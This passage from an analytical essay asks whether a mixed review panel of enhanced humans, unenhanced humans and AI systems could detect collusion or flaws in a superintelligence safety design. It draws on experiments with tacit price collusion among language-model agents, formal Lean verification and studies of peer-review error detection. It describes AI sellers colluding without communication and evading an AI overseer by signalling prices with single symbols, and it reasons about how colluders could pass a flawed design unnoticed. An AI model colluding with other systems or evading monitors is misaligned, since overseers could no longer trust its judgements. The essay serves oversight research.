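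Neither side has proved its case. Drexler wants something like a theorem before people dismiss a promising approach, and quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said the argument for robust collusion relied on many unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof, and grants that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would contain a defector. He also accepts that fairly weak AI systems could fail to cooperate, but doubts they would be strong enough to protect anyone from the more powerful ones that followed.

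The example panel falls between these cases. Its enhanced members might be a step or two beyond Einstein, far short of the minds Yudkowsky is considering, and they might predict an unfamiliar AI system poorly. They would find one another much easier to predict, partly because they share the human psychology that Yudkowsky and Soares count in favour of enhanced people. They could also talk, so they would have less need for the simulation Yudkowsky describes.

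### Members whom the coalition leaves out

Yudkowsky also argues that superintelligences would have no reason to include humans in their bargain. They cooperate because each can predict what the others will do, and humans can't predict them well enough to take part. If people could, he adds, they could negotiate with a single superintelligence and wouldn't need a group of them to check one another.

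For the panel, this suggests that a tacit coalition of enhanced and AI reviewers would leave out the two unenhanced members. Those two would be free to vote honestly, but the three enhanced and two AI reviewers have five votes, so the design would pass 5–2. Any two of the three kinds have at least four votes between them, so under majority voting they can pass a design without the third. An excluded member protects the panel only if the design cannot pass without that member's vote, or if the member can persuade others who are still honest.

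Colluders have to take more risks if they need an unenhanced member who is excluded from their tacit collusion. They would have to make that person an explicit offer, which the person could refuse and report, whereas tacit collusion creates no such witness.

However, the members need not divide by ability. Another participant in the debate argued that if some of the strong entities care at least partly about humans, they might side with the humans against the rest. If one enhanced reviewer on the example panel were honest, the other two would need two more votes instead of one. The honest reviewer, who could follow the whole argument, would also be explaining the flaw to the members the other two hoped to recruit.

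A middle position between Drexler and Yudkowsky holds that careful design can make collusion very unlikely in a large group of AI systems with tightly limited roles, but that two unconstrained systems become almost certain to collude as they approach superintelligence. AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, is an example of the two-system case. If both systems would gain from misleading the judge, each has only one partner to predict.

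The number of separate decisions matters more than the number of seats. If the members of each kind act together, a seven-member panel has only three players, and any two of them can pass the design. To get the protection of a large group, the panel would need members who decide separately and whose agreement is necessary.

### When tacit collusion pays

Economists have a more exact account of tacit collusion, based on a model of sellers who could all charge high prices but are each tempted to undercut the rest. Let C be a seller's profit per round when all collude, D its profit in a round when it undercuts the others, and N its profit per round when all compete, with D > C > N. Suppose that once any seller undercuts the others, they all compete forever.

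The seller's patience, δ, is the value it puts on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. Colluding forever is worth C/(1 − δ). Undercutting once and then competing forever is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Collusion is worth at least as much when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

The numerator is what the seller gains now by cheating. Every seller must meet the condition, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

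*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a simulated market with four sellers. Each earns 0.20 when all charge the price that maximizes their joint profit, and about 0.08 when they compete. A seller who cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34. To sustain collusion, sellers must therefore value the next round at no less than 0.14/0.26, or about 54%, of the present one. A smaller cut, to about 1.61, would be slightly more profitable and would raise the requirement to 56%. Experiments of this kind commonly assume 95%, which is well above either threshold.

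They also have to notice cheating. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to sellers who detect a rival's price cut only with probability ρ:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

With Lee's figures, the patience required for collusion rises from 0.54 to 0.70 if sellers detect half of all cuts, and to 0.85 if they detect a fifth. This supports Drexler's view that hiding members' actions from one another disrupts collusion. But a seller with a patience of 0.95 would still collude if the others detected only about 6% of cuts, so partial secrecy may do little to stop patient members from colluding.

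### Two sellers who differ

Keppo and colleagues then tested which differences between AI sellers break up collusion. In the baseline condition, two copies of an open-weight DeepSeek model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody told them how demand worked or suggested that they collude. Each saw its own past prices, sales and profits and, in most conditions, its rival's past prices. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

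| Sellers | Average price | Lift above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one told to value only the present round | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

Unequal patience and unequal information weakened collusion considerably. In a typical run with unequal information, the seller who could not see its rival's prices kept its price at 1.60. The other seller tried raising its price, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55.

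A difference in ability had almost no effect on the final price. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and one with 14 billion took 458 rounds on average to reach a stable price, compared with 195 for two equal models. Both figures include the 100 consecutive rounds of closely matching prices required to count as stable. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model kept its price high and fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually learned to follow. The larger model then priced slightly below the smaller one and took more of the sales.

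This is a concern for the example panel, because enhanced and unenhanced reviewers differ mainly in ability. It also complicates Yudkowsky's claim that weaker parties cannot join a coalition. The smaller model only had to copy the larger one, not understand it deeply. An unenhanced reviewer could likewise help a scheme succeed by following an enhanced colleague's lead, without understanding the scheme or even knowing that it existed. The gap between these two models is small, though, so the result is weak evidence about cases where the weaker party cannot tell what the stronger one is doing.

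A more fundamental difference did disrupt collusion. Keppo and colleagues paired the DeepSeek model with a Q-learning program, a much simpler system that learns by trial and error which price pays best. The pair did not settle on a stable price within 1,000 rounds. The lift was 2% when the program had stopped learning and 8% when it was still learning. The language model held its price steady to signal cooperation, but the program did not respond.

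More sellers also made collusion harder, but the effect was smaller than in the published figures. The reported price lift was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Keppo and colleagues measured these against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and Lee gives it as 1.33 for four sellers in the same market. Measured against the competitive price for each number of sellers, the lifts are roughly 46%, 23% and 16%. Four sellers therefore colluded about as successfully as two, although they took nearly three times as long, and five never reached a stable price.

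The effects of patience and information were weaker in a more capable model. The lift was 57% with two patient copies of GPT-5-mini, 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal information. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that better models cooperate despite their differences, but the comparison covers only two models, with five runs per condition for the newer one. When both sellers were patient, telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion brought the price down nearly to cost, so its behaviour depended heavily on its instructions.

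### Markets with models from different companies

Lee's experiment used AI sellers built on models from different companies, which makes it a closer match for a panel's AI reviewers. The models were inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In each run, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Lee tested eleven groups of sellers: four with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each group 20 times and scored the results on a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

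In the single-model markets, Claude sellers scored 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. In most runs the GPT sellers drifted to prices above the monopoly level, which drove customers away and reduced their own profits, so their low score does not indicate healthy competition.

Mixing models did not by itself clearly reduce collusion. The mixed markets had an average collusion score of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the single-model markets, and the difference could be chance. Gemini and Claude together scored 0.92, higher than either did alone, while Claude and DeepSeek together scored 0.33, below the average of their separate markets. Only the market with all four models, which scored 0.02, was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. Ten of its 20 runs ended near the competitive level.

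Lee traces the pattern to each model's early behaviour. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting, even when a rival undercut them, so the price tended to stay where it was by then. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore usually settled at a higher price than the partner model's behaviour alone would have produced. In the four-model market, the single Gemini seller faced three rivals that opened lower on average, and one of them, GPT, never stopped changing its price.

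GPT also kept other models from settling on a stable price. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included it reached one, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. An erratic member can evidently upset a tacit arrangement. But a reviewer who votes erratically will also reject sound designs and pass unsound ones, so using one to prevent collusion would make the panel's judgement worse.

Lee describes a related study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of AI models acted as sellers and chose quantities instead of prices. Models from different companies colluded about as much as two copies of the same model. Together with Lee's results, this suggests that choosing AI reviewers from different companies is a weak defence against collusion, just as it was against shared errors. The models' individual tendencies and their responses to one another seem to matter more than the number of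 companies.

### Sellers who can talk

Reviewers normally discuss their work, so a market where sellers can message one another is a useful comparison. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five AI sellers and five AI buyers in an auction where both sides could change their offers over 30 rounds. Each unit cost the sellers 80 and was worth 100 to the buyers, which made 90 the competitive price. The sellers could message one another in most conditions.

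The average trade price was 91.44 when all the sellers were GPT-4.1, 88.63 when all were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 89.37 when three were GPT-4.1 and two were Claude. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and all three prices are close to 90, so there was little collusion for a mixed group to disrupt. The mixed group had the highest average profit, but the uncertainty ranges for profit also overlap widely. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

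Communication and outside pressure had clearer effects. Sellers who could exchange messages made more attempts to coordinate, and the average trade price was 90.52, compared with 87.71 when they could not. When Agrawal and colleagues added an AI overseer that read the messages, the price fell to 86.24. The overseer could punish sellers by limiting them to five characters per message, but some then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, that could still signal prices. A threat from the company's chief executive to shut down sellers with poor profit margins raised the price to 96.26. With both the threat and the overseer, the price was 96.16, so the overseer had almost no effect on sellers under this pressure.

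### From sellers to reviewers

Most of these experiments involve only AI systems, while five of the example panel's seven members are human. Some field evidence comes from markets where software competes with people. As Lee reports, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits Drexler's expectation that unlike members are worse at colluding. But Brown and MacKay found that prices rose for all sellers when some had faster pricing technology than others. A human who can see what the software does may adapt to it without any agreement.

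Reviewers who want different things, know different things or decide in very different ways are probably harder to coordinate, while those who differ only in ability may settle into leading and following. An unenhanced reviewer who shares the enhanced reviewers' institution, funding and hopes for the project would therefore add less protection than an outsider. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *COLOSSEUM* that a colluding group of AI agents succeeded more reliably when it included the agent that controlled shared resources. This suggests paying particular attention to members with special powers, such as a chair.

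The markets differ from a review panel in other ways too. The sellers were told to make money, which high prices do directly, whereas reviewers are told to find flaws and most may have no wish to deceive anyone. Tacit collusion among the sellers also took repeated rounds to develop. The markets that settled in Lee's experiment mostly did so within about 30 rounds, and two patient sellers in a typical run by Keppo and colleagues took about 75. A panel might judge only a few designs, and a design for a superintelligent system could be its last. Reviewers would then have no later rounds in which to learn one another's habits or punish a defector, although they might still meet again in their careers.

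The lack of later rounds gives little assurance against collusion, because reviewers may also have no incentive to defect. A seller who undercuts its rivals immediately takes their customers and profits. A reviewer who breaks with a colluding majority may gain nothing but a clear conscience, and may anger colleagues, unless somebody creates a reward for defecting. Suppose that going along with the scheme is worth 0.20 to a reviewer (C) and voting honestly only 0.10 (D). Then (D − C) is negative, and even a reviewer who cares nothing about the future will go along.

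The most important difference is that a single defector can ruin a price cartel but cannot outvote a colluding majority on a panel. When one of Lee's four sellers cuts its price to 1.50, the profit of each of the others falls from 0.20 to 0.08, about what they would earn by competing. On the example panel, one honest reviewer can lose the vote 6–1, and the design passes as the colluders intended. Under majority voting, the evidence that unlike sellers break up cartels therefore overstates how well unlike reviewers would break up collusion.

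Suppose the three enhanced reviewers have already agreed to pass the flawed design, and each of the other four has an independent 10% chance of joining them. The chance that at least one joins is 34%, and one is enough to pass the design. If the design needed all seven votes, all four would have to join, and the chance of that would be 0.01%. Asking openly is risky, because the first person they approach has a 90% chance of refusing and may tell someone. They run much less risk if they ask nobody and present a confident, united case, hoping that one of the four will follow their lead or miss the flaw.

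## What unenhanced reviewers can catch in work beyond their level

Enhanced reviewers who keep quiet about a flaw succeed only if enough of the other members miss it or give way. The two unenhanced members cannot follow the whole argument, so whether they catch a flaw depends largely on its type and how the author has written up the work.

### Checking without following

To follow a piece of work, a reviewer must understand why the author took each step and how the steps lead to the conclusion. Checking a claim in it only requires a reliable way to find out whether the claim is true, so people can often check claims they could never have worked out. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very long number may be beyond everyone, but if someone announces them, anyone with a computer can multiply them and see whether the result matches the number.

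A recent example is the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture was that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026 an AI model found a map for which this fails. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other people had verified the result by the next morning. They could do this quickly because they only had to check that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which no second map could undo. Neither check requires knowing how the model found the map.

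An argument that a superintelligent system is safe would contain some claims that reviewers can check this cheaply and many that they cannot.

### Six kinds of flaw

Suppose the design the example panel is reviewing has one serious flaw. The table groups the possible flaws by what a reviewer has to do to find them.

| Flaw | What it takes to see it | Can an unenhanced reviewer find it? |
|---|---|---|
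| A false step in a written-out argument | Compare the step with the rule that should justify it | Yes, if the steps are small enough or a computer can check them |
| A contradiction | Put two claims side by side | Yes, if both are in terms the reviewer understands |
| A failed prediction | Run the test and compare the outcome | Yes, if the author commits to a prediction and the test is feasible |
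| A result that does not answer the question asked | Compare what the author showed with what people wanted to know | Often, unless the difference is buried in the definitions |
| A missing consideration | Think of something the author left out | Sometimes, by luck or through unusual experience |
| A wrong choice of concepts | See that a different way of describing the problem is needed | Rarely |

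In the first four cases, the reviewer compares two things that are both available. Unenhanced people even have some advantage in catching results that don't answer the question, because the question is partly about what they would regard as a safe outcome, and they know that at least as well as an enhanced author does.

A missing consideration is harder to see because nothing on the page points to it. When Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, the seven that every AI system missed were all deletions. The safety argument that the example panel reviews might treat the system as a single program, although its owners plan to run thousands of copies that exchange messages. Every sentence in the argument could still be true. An unenhanced reviewer who has managed large computer networks might well ask about the copies, which is a good reason to choose outsiders with varied experience. But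 the author will have a reply, and the reviewer may be unable to tell whether it is sound or just clever.

A wrong choice of concepts is a worse flaw, because work can have it and still pass every other test. A paper might divide an AI system into beliefs and goals, then show that the goals are harmless. If trained networks have no separate part that corresponds to a goal, each step could follow from the last and each test could succeed, but the conclusion would have no bearing on what the system will do. To see the problem, a reviewer needs a better account of how such networks work. An unenhanced reviewer is unlikely to have one, since producing it is one of the main reasons people want enhanced researchers.

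Reviewers can make some flaws easier to find by insisting that the author present the work differently, for example by writing out a vague step in full, stating in ordinary words what the result promises, or predicting the outcome of a test before anyone runs it. Questions alone can be enough. Bailey (2026) recalls in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that Andrew Wiles's first proof of the theorem, from 1993, contained an error that Wiles needed the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to repair. Nick Katz, one of the referees, had found the error by sending Wiles questions about unclear steps. Wiles could answer most of them quickly but had no satisfactory answer to one. But Katz was a leading expert in a neighbouring area and knew which answers to accept. An unenhanced reviewer would more often be able to report only that a step was still unclear to them.

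### The Riemann hypothesis

Reviewers can easily find false steps in a mathematical proof, however far it is beyond their level, if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, where every inference follows fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each inference. Someone who understands none of the ideas in the proof can run the kernel and get the same result as an expert.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, with consequences for how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came with a four-page note but no paper. A person reading one line a minute, full time, would need about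 140 years to read it. Yet the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

The kernel determined whether the conclusion followed from the axioms and definitions. It could not determine whether the definitions expressed the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check several other things.

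Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part one half. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, and it predated the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

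A huge body of code might use different definitions and so prove something that has the right name but a different meaning. Volunteers therefore wrote a short file that states the Riemann Hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) also compared the Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copy, which rules out an unnoticed change to the meaning of "zeta function".

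An author could add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, but Sutherland found that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, had a bug earlier in 2026 that could let it accept a false proof. Several groups therefore checked the proof with other kernels, written independently in different programming languages, and all of them accepted it. Two of these kernels come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

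Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This would be a serious weakness if anyone had to rely on Claude's opinion, but dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same file, and anyone who doubts them can compile it too. An enhanced author's proof could be checked the same way, even if every enhanced reviewer were colluding with the author.

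A version of only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks confirmed it too. Reading it at a line a minute would take about eight months. Shortening the proof made it little more certain that the hypothesis is true, but gave mathematicians a realistic chance of following the argument as well as checking it.

### When the formal statement is wrong

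Statements are not always so easy to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that doesn't say what was intended is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

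Buzzard also looked at a large release of mathematics by OpenAI, in which 290 theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in the code was only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily have assumed it did.

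Some statements are also very long. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked. That is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the formal statement false. This check would not work for a new theorem about AI safety, because nobody would know beforehand whether it should be true.

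Suppose the author on the example panel proves that the system "never takes a prohibited action", but the definition of a prohibited action, thousands of lines down, covers only commands sent to physical machinery. The kernel would accept the proof even if the system could persuade its operators to do anything. An unenhanced reviewer could find this flaw by patiently reading the definitions, without following any of the proof.

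### The Kepler conjecture and the abc dispute

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for about four years. Their leader reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations, and the journal published it anyway.

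Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, completed in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that this took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of code. The referees had been able to understand any part they chose to examine, but the proof was too long for them to check in full. Machine checking removes that obstacle completely, and proofs can now be formalised quickly. AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, so a panel could reasonably expect an author to submit the mathematical parts of a design in machine-checked form.

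In the dispute over the abc conjecture, the difficulty is understanding the proof rather than getting through its volume. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c in which the numbers share no factor. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes that divide any of the three are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. Roughly, the conjecture says that c is very rarely much larger than this product. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof based on a new and very unusual theory called IUT. Colleagues close to Mochizuki vouch for it. In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, reported after a week of discussions in Kyoto that one step, the deduction of Corollary 3.12, was unjustified. A journal run by Mochizuki's institute published the proof in 2021.

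Mochizuki's group and a separate international team, Project LANA, are now working to put the theory into Lean. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes the logic as "rather simple" and values Lean mainly for communicating it to people he thinks have misunderstood it. His group's code is so far a skeleton covering the final part of the disputed step, and is not ready for release. Project LANA takes no side in the dispute and has been working on the theory since before 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the team reported in July that many of its members still found the same deduction unclear. It would not say whether the deduction has a real gap or its members don't understand it deeply enough.

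Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, reads the report as confirming that the published paper has a gap and that its refereeing failed, though he calls this a non-expert opinion. A reader replied with passages that complicate this interpretation. Scholze and Stix had argued that the theory's ways of matching different number scales conflict, and that fixing this would make the final inequality useless. LANA agrees about the conflict but thinks Mochizuki's argument takes another route. That route depends on a different condition, which LANA cannot prove but which is not obviously false.

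An enhanced author's work could easily put a panel in this position. The unenhanced members might usefully identify the exact step they cannot justify, but be unable to tell whether it is wrong. The author's colleagues would assure them that the step is simple. Lean cannot resolve this until someone writes the step out, and in the abc case, the people who say they understand it have not yet published a version that does so. The abc outsiders were also much better placed than unenhanced reviewers would be. Scholze is one of the most accomplished mathematicians alive, and many of the LANA members who find the step unclear are specialists.

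In early December 2026, Alpöge announced that he and an anonymous colleague had obtained the abc conjecture and a long list of related results, relying heavily on Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Levent Alpöge* that the release contains 41 Lean files that state the results, with placeholders where the proofs should be. A complete proof that passes the checks would establish that the conjecture is true, but it would leave open whether Mochizuki's argument for it is sound. A panel should make the same distinction, because a design can be safe even though the argument for its safety is wrong, and the next design that relies on that argument may be unsafe.

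Alpöge also writes in the summary that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition". In mathematics, people can confirm that a new definition was a good choice by seeing what it lets them prove, but a reviewer has no comparable way to tell that an unsuccessful line of work lacks the right definition.

### Why most alignment research has no certificate

A formal proof about an AI system would show that the system has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. The kernel can check that inference. Reviewers still have to decide whether the assumptions are true of the actual machine and whether the property is what people mean by "safe".

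Those decisions were easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the assumptions were three standard axioms and mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis says. For a superintelligent system, the assumptions would have to describe a network with a vast number of learned values, the hardware it runs on, the people who use it and the other AI systems it meets. The property to be proved would have to define concepts such as harm, deception or consent, which thoughtful people disagree about. A formally valid proof can give no protection if its assumptions describe the world incorrectly.

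Some parts of a design allow something close to a certificate. An engineer can prove that a program never writes outside its allotted memory, or that a cryptographic protocol keeps a message secret under stated conditions. If these parts come with machine-checked proofs, unenhanced reviewers can spend their time on the assumptions and definitions. They should also make sure that nobody treats the rest of the design as equally certain. Readers who see "formally verified" on the first page of a report may be less careful with the twenty pages of untested psychology or sociology that follow.

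The rest of the argument would have to rely on experiments, and unenhanced people can judge many of these. If the author predicts that a training method will reduce deception in small models by half, a reviewer can have someone run the experiment. The most important prediction is that the finished system will behave well once it has real power. Nobody can test this safely beforehand, and a sufficiently capable system might behave differently under test. Confidence in this prediction therefore depends on a theory of why good results in small or supervised systems will carry over to the finished one. Missing considerations and wrong concepts do the most damage in that kind of theory.

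### How many planted errors people find

Even on work at their own level, human reviewers miss most serious errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper they sent to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Training made little difference. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not.

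*Who reviews the reviewers?* (Baxt et al., 1998) describes a similar experiment in emergency medicine. The researchers sent an invented manuscript with ten major errors to a journal's reviewers, and 203 replied. Reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Unenhanced reviewers ought to be good at spotting that kind of mismatch between result and question. These reviewers were unpaid and probably spent a few hours on each paper, so a panel with months to study one design should do better. But the papers were ordinary clinical research that the reviewers could have produced themselves.

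*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) comes closer to a mixed panel, because people had to judge an AI reviewer's verdicts. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, with a warning that the system could be wrong, and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

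The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted scores that the researchers counted as valid, and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They noticed undeserved praise somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%).

Suppose one verdict in five is wrong. On these figures, an expert's objection raises the chance that the verdict is wrong from 20% to 52%, while the absence of an objection lowers it only to about 13%. An objection is therefore a good reason to look again, but silence is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Two such experts would together catch 69% of the errors if their misses were independent, and 54% if their misses had the correlation of 0.6 assumed earlier for reviewers of one kind.

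Detection would probably be lower for work beyond the reviewers' level, because Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video itself. One biology video also contained a genuine error that required outside knowledge to catch. It said that DNA replicates during the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but DNA replicates before division begins. All 12 experts had rated the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the error. The fact is in school textbooks, so the raters could have checked it in a minute if anything had prompted them to.

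### Which kinds of AI help improve checking

An AI reviewer could provide that prompt, but how it does so matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking whether AI-written statements were factually correct. An AI assistant made them more accurate overall. But when the assistant showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, people relied on it too much and tended to accept its mistakes. When it showed only search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately.

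This is probably because people can simply agree with a verdict that comes with a fluent explanation, whereas they have to reach their own conclusion from a set of sources. The same presumably applies to help from an enhanced colleague, whose explanations would be even more persuasive and whose standing would add pressure to agree. When an unenhanced reviewer asks about a doubtful step, the test data, a worked example or a small case to try would help more than an assurance that the step is fine.

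Bridgers and colleagues also combined human and AI judgements without having either side persuade the other. They used the AI's rating where the AI was confident and a human's rating elsewhere, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. This depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Researchers can measure that for factual statements because they know the answers, but nobody knows the answers for a new alignment theory.

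Showing reviewers evidence also works unusually well for fact-checking. If a web page confirms a date, anyone can read it, and it exists independently of the person who made the claim. The evidence for an enhanced author's design might be thousands of experimental records that mean little without the author's theory. An AI reviewer would have to choose which records to show, and an unenhanced member could not easily tell if it chose badly.

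## What AI reviewers catch and miss

The better an AI reviewer is at reviewing, the more the other panel members can trust its choice of evidence. As of late 2026, AI reviewers often write better comments on ordinary papers than human experts do, and they find many errors that people overlook. They are worse at judging which errors matter most, and there is little evidence on how well they review when the author is much more capable than they are.

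### AI reviews against very good human ones

The most favourable result comes from Harvard University. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) collected 124 papers that university faculty had sent to rapidPeer, a service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. The 134 human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

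Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the AI and human reviews on the topics relevant to each paper. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the paired reviews without knowing who wrote which.

The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. AI judges can favour AI-written text, so King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style.

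A verification panel needs to know whether a reviewer would notice the one flaw that makes a design unsafe. Comparing two reviews can't measure this if nobody knows what flaws the papers contain. If both reviewers overlooked a fatal error, the judge would probably overlook it too, and would prefer whichever review had more useful suggestions. rapidPeer also asks for constructive comments on the whole paper, which King and Worthington contrast with looking for a fatal flaw on page 3 in order to stop reading. The human reviewers' job was therefore somewhat different from a panel's. The low rate of incorrect claims is more directly useful, because a panel has to investigate every serious objection it receives.

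AI reviews also tend to be long. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), reviews by a GPT model listed a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for human reviewers. On papers from one machine-learning conference, the GPT reviews covered 52% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, while one human reviewer covered 27% of what the others had raised. Adjusting for length removed most of that lead.

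Other comparisons are less one-sided. According to *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the project page for the earlier study of papers in Nature-family journals, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington mention two recent studies of medical journals that disagree. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

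The AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review in addition to the human ones. Authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human reviews at identifying technical errors, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). Ratings of error detection are closer to what a panel needs, but they are still opinions, and nobody can credit or blame a reviewer for an error that everyone missed.

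### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers can measure detection directly if they know where the errors are. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to alter machine-learning papers so that each contained an error that broke one of its main claims. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and included clean copies to measure how often the reviewers raised false alarms. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) planted contradictions in conference papers, then tested the same reviewer on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake.

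| Errors | Published | Best reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 713 planted errors that break a main claim | November 2025 | GPT 5 | 39%, within ten guesses |
| 177 planted errors in astrophysics papers | November 2026 | Skepthical, a system that combines several models | 71% |
| 180 planted errors in machine-learning papers | November 2026 | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |
| Planted contradictions of a main claim | October 2026 | Four reviews by a system running Claude Sonnet 4 | Over 70% |
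| Real errors in withdrawn papers | October 2026 | The same system | 16–26% |

The 39% in the first row is low partly by design. Xi and colleagues had models write the errors, then discarded any error that the model that wrote it judged too easy or could find itself. Only about 5% of GPT 5's errors passed this and the other filters. The models are also more than a year old. But the remaining errors are the kind a panel should worry about most, since each was hard to see and undermined a central claim.

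The tests by Zubeldia and colleagues used newer models, and the results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A 978-line prompt with detailed instructions on what to check raised Claude's rate to 53% and Gemini's to 37% but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

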